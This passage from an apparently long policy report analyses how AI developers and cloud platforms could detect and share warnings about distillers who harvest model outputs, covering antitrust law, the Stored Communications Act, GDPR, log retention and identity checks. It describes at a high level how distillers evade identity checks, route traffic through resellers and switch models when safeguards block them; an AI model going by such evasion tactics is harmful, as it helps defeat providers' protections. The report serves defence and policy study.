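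Distillers can change their material much more easily than propagandists can. Propagandists want people to see a particular video, so altering it beyond recognition defeats the purpose. A distiller only needs the answer, and can have a language model write a thousand versions of the question. Mistakes also do more harm to the people affected. A wrongly matched video may lead a platform to delete one post, whereas wrongly closing an API account can shut down a company's product.

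Emma Llansó of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected in *Platforms Want Centralized Censorship. That Should Scare You* (2019) that outsiders could not check what companies had put in GIFCT's database. Auditing a prompt database would be harder, because auditors would need access to private customer text.

A smaller version could still be useful. Members could store fingerprints of templates that investigators had already tied to a campaign and give each one an expiry date. They could use matches to start an investigation, but a match would be a poor basis for an automatic ban.

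### Evidence from cybersecurity

Since 2016 the US government has run Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a service that lets companies and public bodies automatically exchange signs of cyberattacks. Although the service was fast and free, Nextgov's *Only 6 Non-Federal Groups Share Cyber Threat Info with Homeland Security* (2018) found that nearly all participants outside the federal government were only receiving information more than two years after the launch.

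Indicators also often lacked the context recipients needed to act on them, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022). A later audit, *CISA Faces Challenges Sharing Cyber Threat Information as Required by the Cybersecurity Act of 2015* (2024), found that participation fell from 304 organisations in 2020 to 135 in 2022. The number of indicators fell by 93%, partly because one federal agency stopped contributing over security concerns. A service can therefore have hundreds of participants and still depend on a few. The Forum has only six members, so losing one that sees a lot of distillation would be serious.

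AIS may be too pessimistic a comparison, since it served a wide range of organisations with different needs. The Forum, whose few members face similar attackers, is more like FS-ISAC, the sharing centre that banks have kept going since 1999 even though they compete. FS-ISAC's longevity suggests that rivals find such arrangements worth paying for, although it doesn't show how many attacks they prevent.

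Xander Bouwman and colleagues compared two expensive commercial threat-intelligence services in *A Different Cup of TI?* (2020). For 22 groups of attackers that both services tracked, only 2.5 to 4.0% of their indicators overlapped on average, depending on the type of indicator. Each service evidently detected things the other missed, which is a good argument for sharing. The low overlap also means that one company often cannot confirm another's indicator from its own records.

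Kurt Thomas and colleagues at Google tested something closer to distillation in *The Abuse Sharing Economy* (2016). They examined 45 million internet addresses used to abuse six Google services over two weeks. An average service could block 14% of its abusive traffic by using addresses that other services had reported, but blocking every such address produced far too many false positives. All six services belonged to one company, so legal barriers and rivalry do not explain the modest result. AI companies might see more overlap, because transfer stations often sell access to several developers' models. But transfer stations that route traffic through home internet connections would also put more innocent households on a shared blocklist.

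#### Why rivals hold back

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn, 2003) analyses companies' incentives to share security information. Sharing can reduce what companies need to spend on security, but each company is tempted to use the others' information and contribute none of its own. Sharing therefore creates an ordinary free-rider problem, which the basic defence game did not have.

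Suppose it costs company A 1 unit to check and clean an indicator. Sending it to company B reduces the chance of a leak from B's model by 15 percentage points, and such a leak would cost each company 5 units. Each company therefore gains 0.75 units on average. Together they gain 1.5 for a cost of 1, but A bears the whole cost and gains only 0.75, so it keeps the indicator to itself. If B sends back an equally useful indicator about a separate threat to A's model, each company pays 1 and gains 1.5. The exchange is then worthwhile for both, provided that each can tell whether the other is doing its part.

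Competition does not necessarily make sharing less worthwhile. In *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005), Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose found that companies in their model gained more from sharing when their products were closer substitutes. US officials have put the potential loss from distillation at billions of dollars of annual profit, according to an anonymous source in the Hindustan Times article. If that is roughly right, the staff time needed to prepare indicators is a minor obstacle. Legal risk and the embarrassment of revealing a weakness are probably bigger ones.

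### Bilateral exchange, a forum or a clearing house

Companies could share indicators in pairs, through a members' forum, or through a central clearing house that collects and processes reports for everyone.

| Arrangement | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral exchange | Sensitive details of a live investigation | Other hosts learn nothing |
| Members' forum | Confirmed templates, new extraction methods and common standards | Non-members stay outside, and members may contribute little |
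| Central clearing house | Combined counts and matching across many companies | One leak can expose everyone's data, and weak reports can swamp useful ones |

Sharing between two companies is easiest to start, and OpenAI has already worked with other providers to disrupt accounts in its July case. Two companies can also see fairly easily whether each is getting something in return. But the number of relationships grows quickly as more companies take part, with 15 needed to connect every pair among six companies and 45 among ten.

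A clearing house needs only one connection to each company. It could run the pooled alarm described earlier without learning any company's own count. Suppose three companies have counts of x, y and z, and each pair agrees on a secret random number: r, s or t. They report

x + r + s, y − r + t and z − s − t.

The random numbers cancel, so the clearing house learns only the total, x + y + z. If one company fails to report, the numbers no longer cancel, although more elaborate versions of the method can handle this. The companies would still have to count the same kind of request, and after an alarm each would have to search its own traffic.

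Meserole told Congress that strengthening existing channels would be faster than building new institutions, and that sharing should favour useful signals over volume. The history of AIS supports the advice about volume. Existing channels are also the quickest option for the Forum's six members. CNAS would also build on the Forum, and would have the government's proposed AI information-sharing centre handle broader threats.

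The choice is harder for companies outside the Forum. The Forum's members fund it and have representatives on its board. An aggregator that joined would share evidence about its customers with the developers whose models it resells, and those developers might prefer to sell to the same customers directly. The aggregator could take part more easily if a clearing house kept customer records confidential.

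## Antitrust and privacy limits on sharing

The companies that would share warnings about distillers compete for the same customers, so antitrust law applies to what they do together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The agreement need not be in writing, and a customer or competitor harmed by it can sue for three times the loss. Courts weigh the good and bad effects of most agreements under the rule of reason, but they condemn a few kinds, such as price-fixing, regardless of any benefits.

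Fear of such lawsuits has already limited cooperation between developers. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Meserole told Congress in June that the Frontier Model Forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Two months earlier, Bloomberg had reported that three members were sharing information to detect distillation. Both accounts could be true if lawyers let the companies share signs of a distillation campaign but not plan a response.

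Privacy law sets a separate limit, which depends on whose data is shared rather than on what competitors agree. A message can therefore comply with antitrust law and still break privacy law.

### Sharing signs, setting terms and cutting off customers

Rivals run the least antitrust risk when they share technical indicators and each decides alone what to do about them. The Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925). Cement makers sold builders the cement for a particular job at a guaranteed price. When prices rose, some builders ordered the full amount for one job from several makers and got more than they needed for it. No single maker could see this, so the makers exchanged details of their contracts. The Court held that sellers could share information to protect themselves from fraud. It found no agreement on prices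 or on whom to supply.

Agreeing on common terms is riskier, though how risky depends on the term. A shared standard for checking new customers' identities might make every service safer, so a court would probably weigh that benefit against the burden on customers. But an agreement to charge for blocked requests, as Anthropic already does on its own, would come close to price-fixing. In *Catalano v. Target Sales* (1980), the Supreme Court condemned beer wholesalers' agreement to stop giving retailers credit without further inquiry, because credit terms are part of the price. The large developers' terms all forbid customers to train competing models on outputs, which is lawful if each company chose that term independently. If the companies agreed on it, they would be agreeing not to compete for customers who want to buy the right to train on outputs.

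Antitrust law complicates the weakest-link game, in which each developer will defend its model if it trusts the others to defend theirs. A mutual promise to do so would provide that trust, but it would be an agreement between competitors about whom to serve and on what terms. Published test results would carry less antitrust risk.

Agreeing to cut off a named customer, which antitrust lawyers call a group boycott, is also legally dangerous. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers jointly refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal and would have been even if the copying had been unlawful in every state. AI developers would have a better case than the designers, because they would be refusing to serve the copier itself, which would have lied to get access. *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific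 Stationery* (1985) also limited automatic illegality mainly to boycotts by groups that have market power or control something competitors need. The leading developers might well fit that description.

Developers seldom need a joint ban, however. Since *United States v. Colgate* (1919), sellers have generally been free to choose their customers, so each developer can close a distiller's accounts for its own reasons.

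### The 2014 policy statement

A similar problem arose with cyberattacks, when some companies would not share information about them with competitors because their lawyers had warned of antitrust risks. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, declared that properly designed sharing was "not likely to raise antitrust concerns", as Braverman (2014) reports in *FTC, DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement Encouraging Private Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*.

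The agencies reasoned that threat data is usually technical and limited in scope, unlike future prices, output or business plans, according to the Benton Institute's *Justice Department, Federal Trade Commission Issue Antitrust Policy Statement*. They also warned companies not to use sharing as "a cover to fix prices, allocate markets, or otherwise limit competition", as quoted in the National Law Review.

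Most distillation indicators fit this reasoning, since a rival learns nothing about prices from a relay address or the fingerprint of a grading template. Other useful facts are more sensitive. MiniMax redirected its traffic when a new Claude model came out, so advance notice of a release would help other developers prepare for such a surge, but competitors should not exchange release dates. Daily request counts could also reveal how well a rival's business is doing, unless a clearing house learns only the total.

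The statement reassured companies, but Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) points out that it created no safe harbour, meaning a defined set of actions for which the law guarantees protection. Private plaintiffs could still sue, and Braverman adds that the statement did not reduce liability under privacy laws.

### Does the 2015 Act cover distillation?

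Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with each other and with the government for a cybersecurity purpose, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". The Act exempts this sharing from antitrust law and bars lawsuits over it. Before sharing, companies must remove personal information that they know is not directly related to the threat. The Act does not permit price-fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of customer lists or future competitive plans.

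The Act's protection depends on whether distillation is a "cybersecurity threat". The definition covers actions that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of an information system or the information on it. It excludes actions that solely involve breaking a consumer service's terms. CNAS says that signals of distillation do not fit neatly into frameworks like this, because distillers abuse a commercial service instead of breaking into a network or planting malware. Just Security goes further, saying that the Act does not cover current AI risks.

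That seems too sweeping. The Act's definition of an indicator includes methods of defeating a security control. A developer that has banned a company, or blocks its country, can reasonably call its identity checks a security control and fake accounts a way of defeating it. Getting a model to reveal its encrypted reasoning also looks like an attack on the confidentiality of information. The argument is much weaker when a customer uses a genuine account, pays for ordinary answers and trains a model on them. The exclusion for consumer terms might not apply to a business contract for an API, but the developer would still have to show harm to its system or information. No court seems to have decided the question.

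The Act's future is also uncertain. It expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress extended it to 30 January 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?*). It lapsed again until a law of 3 February revived it retroactively (Brown, 2026, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). The latest stopgap keeps it in force until 11 December 2026. Industry groups want Congress to use the annual defence bill to extend it to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a long-term renewal while seeking changes to address free speech.

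After a lapse, the Act still protects sharing that took place while it was in force, but not new sharing. Some organisations stopped sharing threat data altogether during the 2025 lapse, according to a security executive in Alger's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (2026). Developers who rely on a doubtful reading of the Act have even more reason to worry about its expiry.

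### Prompts, account records and the Stored Communications Act

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what online services may disclose about the public's communications. A provider covered by the Act may not disclose the contents of a message to anyone unless an exception applies. The provider may disclose customer records, including payment details, to anyone except a government body, which needs legal process or a separate exception.

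CNAS says the Act restricts disclosure of both content and records, and wants guidance confirming that the Act's exceptions cover account and network signals. The restriction on records limits sharing between private companies less than CNAS implies, because the Act already lets providers give such records to other companies. Contracts and other privacy laws may still forbid it.

Sharing prompts is harder to justify. The Act lets a provider disclose contents when necessary to protect "the rights or property of the provider", but if Anthropic sends OpenAI a distiller's prompt so that OpenAI can protect its own models, Anthropic is not obviously protecting its own property. Anthropic could argue that a campaign against both companies is easier to stop if both investigate, and that it needs OpenAI's findings to defend Claude. This argument is stronger for one prompt in a live investigation than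 for a constant feed of prompts to every member of a forum. CNAS calls the exception's application to industry-wide sharing unsettled.

It is unclear whether a prompt's hash counts as contents, which the statute defines as any information about a communication's substance or meaning. CNAS treats hashed prompts as non-content signals, and a hash is unreadable. But the recipient can use it to confirm that a customer sent a particular text, which is some information about the substance. It would be harder to argue that an embedding is not contents, because researchers have recovered much of the original text from embeddings.

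It is also unclear whether the Act covers AI models, because Congress wrote it with email and rented computer processing in mind. A company that answers a prompt might be doing such processing for the customer, or it might be the recipient of the customer's message. The Act lets a recipient consent to disclosure, so in the second case the company could perhaps give consent itself. Developers could reduce the uncertainty by obtaining customers' consent in their terms of service, but a distiller using a stolen identity cannot consent for the person it was stolen from.

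### European users and promises to customers

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects account records as well as contents. It applies to American developers that offer services to people in the EU and covers any information about an identifiable person. An IP address or an employee's email address usually qualifies, but facts about a company alone do not.

The GDPR does not forbid sharing personal data for security. A company may process personal data for a legitimate interest if this is necessary and the individual's interests do not outweigh it. The preamble mentions fraud prevention and network security as examples of such interests. The company should send no more data than the purpose requires. The recipient normally has to tell the individual where it got the data, but can withhold the notice if giving it would seriously undermine an investigation.

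Data may still fall under the GDPR after names are removed. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data may be personal for the company that can decode it but not for a recipient who has no reasonable means of doing so. A member of a clearing house might therefore hold fingerprints that are personal data only for the company that created them.

| Information sent to another company | Stored Communications Act | GDPR |
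|---|---|---|
| Readable prompt | Needs an exception | Often personal, and may concern third parties |
| Hash of a prompt template | Unsettled | Personal if the holder can link it to someone |
| Internet address or payment record | Allowed as a customer record | Usually personal if it concerns an individual |
| Total number of suspicious requests | Allowed | Not personal if it identifies nobody |

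The GDPR also restricts important decisions made about people without human involvement. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same rule could apply to a developer that shares confidence scores if other companies use them to ban people automatically.

A company's own promises can be stricter than either law. If Amazon sent Anthropic a suspicious prompt despite its promise to Bedrock customers, it could face breach-of-contract claims, and the FTC can treat a broken privacy promise as a deceptive practice. The promise as CNAS quotes it covers inputs and outputs but does not mention payment records or internet addresses, so it may allow some sharing. Amazon could also change its terms to allow disclosure when it suspects distillation, but it would have to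 persuade banks, hospitals and other cautious customers to accept the change.

### Guidance and a proposed safe harbour

CNAS proposed in June that the Justice Department and FTC issue joint guidance on distillation, modelled on the 2014 statement. The guidance would state that properly designed sharing of distillation signals does not raise antitrust concerns, and that account indicators, network origins, behaviour patterns and hashed prompts fall within the Stored Communications Act's exceptions. CNAS would exclude legitimate users' personal information and unrelated commercial data from sharing. It accepts that guidance can only clarify the existing exceptions.

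The antitrust half of the guidance would be more useful than the privacy half. The two agencies decide when to bring federal antitrust cases, so their opinion would help companies judge the risk of facing one. When private companies share data with each other, the main risk under the Stored Communications Act is a customer lawsuit, which neither agency can prevent. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that courts may find agency guidance persuasive in private cases but do not have to follow it.

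The agencies have not published such guidance. They withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024 and were still revising them in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In September Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier developer that had a concern and referred to the 2014 statement. By October the department was reportedly considering guidance on AI safety.

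A U.S. Senate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would offer firmer protection by allowing companies to exchange information or assistance about specified AI security risks without violating antitrust law. The risks include distillation by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or by entities they control, if it significantly threatens national security. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that any part of its conduct with another purpose was insubstantial. Companies receiving information would need internal controls on how they use it.

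The burden of proof could be hard to meet because developers want to exchange indicators early, often before anyone knows who is behind a campaign. The bill also covers a model's vulnerability to unauthorised access if this creates a substantial risk of one of the other listed harms, which might protect some early sharing. But evidence about an ordinary commercial copycat, such as an American or French company, could fall outside the bill. A developer mainly worried about lost sales would also struggle to show that security was its exclusive purpose.

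The bill has a separate exemption for agreements to delay or "otherwise" limit the release or use of AI, if the companies notify the Justice Department first. According to a summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office (2026), boycotts would remain illegal, but the bill's sentence about boycotts applies only to information sharing and assistance. Two developers could argue that jointly banning a distiller limits the "use" of AI and so qualifies under the exemption for limiting release or use. Congress should settle whether that exemption covers joint bans before passing the bill, since courts condemn some group boycotts without weighing their benefits.

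The sponsors introduced the bill on 23 July, and the U.S. House version went to the Judiciary Committee. Google is among the bill's supporters. The fullest case for it is an article in Just Security, written by people whose institute drafted an earlier proposal and advised the sponsors. The bill deals only with antitrust, so it would not resolve the questions about prompts and the Stored Communications Act.

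### What the dispute over slowing AI has to do with distillation

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow AI development and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued all four companies in a federal court in California, as Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The subscribers allege that the companies unlawfully agreed to slow progress, which would make their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

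The suit does not mention warnings about distillers, and a ruling against the companies would do little to settle whether such warnings are lawful, because an agreement to slow development restricts what the companies sell, whereas they can share a relay address without restricting anything. The case still shows a procedural risk, since the plaintiffs sued in less than a week and rely heavily on public statements as evidence of an agreement. If two developers banned a customer shortly after exchanging indicators, that customer could make a similar allegation.

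FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in response to the calls for an exemption that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and antitrust relief, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The same article reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to talk about safety. Lehane's view weakens the claim that antitrust law makes cooperation impossible, although general safety discussions are easier to defend than planning a response to a particular customer.

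The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, contains antitrust experts' answers to a question about the same dispute. The Chamber, a business lobby, asked whether the law should specially protect rivals who agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. One cited *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), in which the Supreme Court refused to let engineers justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that it protected public safety. Others recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a specific plan.

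Nobody asked these experts about distillation, so their doubts about an exemption for coordinated releases do not show that they would oppose one for technical warnings, which pose less danger to competition. Those who think existing law is adequate for coordinated releases would presumably think the same about sharing indicators. The suggested review letter would also suit indicator sharing, because developers could describe a fixed set of indicators and rules for using them. Just Security objects that such reviews often take months. That is far too slow for a live campaign but less of a problem for a permanent sharing scheme.

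### Two developers and one payment card

Suppose developer A finds 300 fake accounts paid for with the same 40 cards. It sends developer B a fingerprint of each card, a code calculated from the card number, and B finds accounts on its own service paid for with 12 of those cards. Both companies then ban the accounts.

If A only reported suspected fraud, and B investigated and made its own decision, the exchange looks much like the one in *Cement Manufacturers*. If A had written "we will ban them if you do", it would look like a boycott. Most real cases would fall somewhere in between. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs cannot proceed with a case merely by alleging that competitors behaved alike. But a banned customer could point to A's message as well as the matching bans, and might add that companies do not normally turn away paying customers. B's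 best defence would be a record, made at the time, of what it found in its own logs, which it would not have if its rule were to ban every match automatically.

The 2015 Act might protect the exchange, since a card used to pay for fake accounts is an attribute of the method used to get past identity checks. It would not protect an agreement to ban. If A sent fingerprints for all its customers so that B could search them, that would look too much like exchanging a customer list.

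Under the Stored Communications Act, A may give B the payment records because B is a private company. The GDPR is stricter if a card belongs to someone in the EU. An ordinary hash protects a card number as poorly as it does an internet address. If the six-digit issuer prefix is known, a 16-digit number has only a billion possible values, few enough to hash and check one by one, because the last digit is a check digit calculated from the rest. The companies would need private set intersection to protect the cards they do not have in common.

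Some distillers pay with stolen cards, so a card's fingerprint may identify a fraud victim who may also use that card for an honest account at B. B should therefore check each account's behaviour before banning it.

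## Duties of cloud platforms and resellers

Amazon may be the only company able to recognise a distiller who uses Claude through Bedrock, but no US law obliges it to look for one. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise comparing activity across developers, cloud platforms and aggregators, but there is no penalty for ignoring this advice. A contract or statute could impose a duty, though its effect would depend on what each platform can see, what it has promised customers, and how easily a distiller could get round the duty.

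### Who runs the model and who keeps the logs

When Amazon adds a model to Bedrock, it copies the developer's software into an account that its Bedrock team runs. There is one such account per developer in each region, according to the Amazon Web Services documentation page *Data protection*. Developers have no access to these accounts, so they cannot see the logs, prompts or answers. Microsoft makes a similar promise about the OpenAI models it sells through Azure.

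Cloud platforms play different roles in supplying AI models. When Claude became available on Microsoft's platform in November 2025, Anthropic ran it on its own servers and Microsoft handled access and billing. Google sells Claude as well as its own Gemini models, which it both develops and hosts. A law that put duties on "cloud platforms" would therefore have to specify which company runs the model that answers a request.

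Many business customers also want zero data retention, which means the host discards each request after processing it. On Bedrock, this setting stops AWS from writing requests or responses to persistent storage, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Filters can still check each request as it passes, but nobody can later search the text for a pattern spread over several weeks.

AWS's policy, *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, allows it to run automated checks for breaches of its own terms and the developer's, and to store or review content in limited circumstances. The large developers' terms forbid training competing models, so the policy is broad enough to cover distillation. It is less clear whether AWS looks for it. An older version, *Abuse detection*, gives incitement to violence as an example of what the classifiers detect, and a classifier for that would not flag a grading rubric. The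 older version also allowed AWS to share its classifiers' metrics with developers. If those metrics included a count of suspicious grading requests, AWS could contribute to the pooled alarm described earlier without any customer's text leaving Amazon.

Some developers already impose a stronger duty by contract. According to AWS's notes on the relevant setting, they make human review by Amazon a condition of access to their models. Amazon's reviewers, but not the developer, can then read what customers send.

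### The dispute over 30 days of logs

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* set a 30-day retention period for prompts and outputs on every platform that offers its most capable models, including Fable. Anthropic argued that the most sophisticated misuse is spread over many tasks, sessions and accounts, so a host that checks each exchange separately and then deletes it will miss the pattern. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic did not explain why it needed 30 days.

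To use certain models on Bedrock, customers had to accept a setting that let AWS keep their data and share it with the model's developer. That was hard to reconcile with AWS's assurance that it never shares inputs and outputs with developers. Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock* objected that regulated and European companies used Bedrock because the developer never saw their data. Without that guarantee, it argued, they would just be buying Claude with fewer features. AWS now labels the setting "legacy".

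Large customers also pushed back. Palantir pressed Anthropic for an irrevocable promise of zero retention, and Nvidia limited Claude to less sensitive work, according to Global Security Mag's *Palantir, Nvidia and Booz Allen restrict AI models over data security concerns*. In August, OpenAI announced its own zero-retention offer, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

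Anthropic then worked out a compromise with more than 100 customers and the three large cloud companies, announced in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026). The customer stores the 30 days of data in its own cloud account and holds the encryption keys. The cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which scans the data from time to time. If the software finds something, the customer gets an alert with details, while Anthropic gets an alert but no access to the data, as Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. An early version came out in late November.

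This design suits a bank worried about misuse by an employee or by someone with a stolen password. It is much less suited to distillation, because the customer who receives the detailed alert may be the distiller. A campaign spread over many customers would also leave only part of the evidence in each customer's separate store. Anthropic's stated targets are cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen credentials. The scans might still catch a transfer station that uses a legitimate company's stolen key, since that company would want to know. But the retention rule does not cover Anthropic's latest Opus model, and Zhipu allegedly switched to an older Opus when Fable's safeguards hindered it.

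OpenAI is testing a system that would hide prompts from OpenAI even during processing. If such systems spread, a host would have to run its classifiers inside the sealed part of the system to detect distillation from the text.

### What a platform gains and loses

Distillers are paying customers unless they use stolen cards, and every check on customers weakens the privacy that platforms sell. Platforms also host open-weight models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, so if distillation improves those models, platforms can offer a better product at a low price. Customers want these models, so hosting them doesn't show that platforms tolerate distillation. The models' developers also have little power to punish a platform for closing accounts, because they have already published the weights.

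Some cloud providers also have a financial interest in preventing unauthorised distillation. Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested billions in OpenAI. Google and Microsoft also build their own models. Unauthorised distillation therefore harms these three companies more than it would harm a neutral host, though probably less than it harms the developer whose model is copied.

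CNAS notes that a platform's security, trust-and-safety and sales teams may each hold part of the evidence, and that the platform's contract with the developer may not specify who should act on it. The easiest improvement would be to name a responsible team on each side in the contract.

### Six possible duties

#### Checking who the customer is

A platform could verify each customer's identity and find out who ultimately owns the business. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued ID before they could use some of its most advanced models through its API. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Under the same rule, Alibaba's alleged network of nearly 5,000 accounts would have needed thousands of IDs instead of disposable email addresses.

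Thousands of verified accounts may not be a serious expense for a distiller. If each cost $50 on the grey market, a figure invented for illustration, 5,000 would cost $250,000. By comparison, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost roughly $7.5 million to $19 million at $5 per million tokens, using Lambert's range of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The platform pays for the identity checks, and honest customers face delays and have to hand over documents they would rather keep private.

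Cloud platforms find it harder to establish who owns a customer than who the customer is. Anthropic alleges that MiniMax worked through a shell company with no obvious links to it. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to the government, so a platform has to rely on commercial databases and the customer's word.

Identity checks do not stop someone who steals a verified customer's credentials. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that used keys stolen from genuine customers to resell access to OpenAI's models on Azure. The defendants it named were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom.

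Developers' own records also have gaps. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it couldn't block only foreign persons at short notice, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026).

#### Limiting resale

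Transfer stations depend on resale, so a platform could forbid customers from passing on access without permission. This is difficult because thousands of legitimate products do something very similar. A company that sells a homework helper, for example, also sends many strangers' requests through one account.

A narrower duty would let businesses serve their own users but require them to tag each request with a fixed code for the user who sent it. The codes need not reveal names. The host could then block one user of the homework helper without closing the whole product, and could notice if a single "pupil" sent 50,000 grading requests. Software companies would bear the cost, which should be small because most already keep user accounts. The duty would catch a distiller hiding among an honest company's users, but it would fail if the distiller ran the company, because it could invent a new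 code for every few requests.

#### Keeping logs

Storing a trillion tokens of text, about 4 terabytes, costs only about $92 a month at Amazon's list price of 2.3 cents per gigabyte. The larger burden falls on customers. Help Net Security reports that some would have had to notify their own clients, rework contracts and satisfy internal rules before letting another company hold their data.

A host can detect some distillation campaigns even after deleting the prompts. If it keeps daily counts and adds them up over several weeks, it can find a campaign too small to trigger a daily alarm. But it has to decide in advance what to count, and it needs stored text to search past traffic for a prompt template that another company has just discovered.

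A sensible duty might therefore require providers to keep counts and fingerprints for all customers, and full text only for accounts that have already raised suspicion. This would avoid storing most businesses' text, but it would also miss the text from the early part of each campaign. A distiller could also choose models or hosts that keep no records.

#### Running the developer's detection tools

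Amazon already runs copies of developers' software, so a developer could supply a distillation detector along with its model. The platform would run the detector, and the developer would never see the prompts. Anthropic's enterprise system shows that the large cloud companies will accept a similar arrangement, and the checks on Claude's earlier reasoning already cover customers who use Claude through those companies.

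The developer pays to build the detector and the platform pays to run it. Anthropic's filters for questions about dangerous weapons give a rough idea of the running cost. In 2025 the first version added 23.7% to the computing needed for each answer, but by early 2026 Anthropic had reduced the increase to about 1%.

Such a detector would catch known tricks for extracting reasoning, and a platform with little interest in preventing distillation would not have to design its own. It would miss requests that look like ordinary work, and it would go out of date unless the platform installed updates quickly. Each extra copy would also be one more that a disloyal employee could leak to a distiller.

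#### Reporting suspicion

A platform could have a duty to report suspected distillers to the developer, an industry clearing house or the government. Reports would help most when each organisation can see only part of a campaign. The main danger is that platforms would report far too much.

Banks have had a similar duty for decades. US anti-money-laundering law requires them to identify customers, monitor transactions and report suspicious ones to the Treasury, which received about 4.6 million such reports in the 2023 financial year. *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a US Government Accountability Office study of 11 banks, found that compliance took about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1% at each of the three largest. A reporting duty would probably also burden a start-up that hosts models more than it would burden Amazon.

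Banks' suspicious activity reports are useful to investigators, but banks have to sort through many alerts to produce them. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks and wants lighter rules, surveyed 19 of them for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017 those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on 4% of the reports, but that figure leaves out investigators who search the reports without contacting the bank. The Government Accountability Office estimated that more than 72% of the relevant staff at six federal agencies had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018.

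Előd Takáts explained the excess in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). A bank that faces a fine for missing a criminal, and nothing for reporting an innocent customer, will report almost everyone. The government then struggles to find the important cases. If a report costs the company c, the fine is F and the probability that the customer is guilty is p, reporting pays whenever

p × F > c.

If the fine for failing to report a distiller were $1 million and each report cost $500, a platform would report anyone with more than a 0.05% chance of being a distiller. That could include most customers who grade answers in bulk. Raising the fine makes this over-reporting worse. Takáts suggests lower fines and a fee for each report. A distillation rule could instead require two independent kinds of evidence before a report, such as a matching template and a false identity.

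US banks can also warn each other about suspected money laundering, with legal protection, if they register with the Treasury first. That voluntary scheme is probably a better model for AI companies than compulsory reporting, because the warnings would go to companies that can block the account.

#### Cutting off access

Blocking the account is the only one of these duties that directly stops the collection of model outputs. The platform loses the sales and may have to compensate customers it blocks by mistake. A customer may also run its website and databases from the same cloud account, so any legal duty to block should apply only to model access.

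Identity checks become a serious obstacle to distillers when the platform also closes their accounts within hours. At its peak, the alleged Alibaba campaign sent about 850 requests a day through each account. At that rate, an account that lasted 30 days would yield 25,500 exchanges, while one that lasted two hours would yield about 71. If a verified account costs $50, as in the earlier example, it adds a fifth of a cent to the cost of each exchange over 30 days, but 70 cents over two hours. The tokens themselves cost 5 to 12.5 cents per exchange. A distiller with a large supply of stolen keys would pay less, and one that moved to a platform that closes accounts more slowly would avoid most of the added cost.

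### Aggregators and routing software

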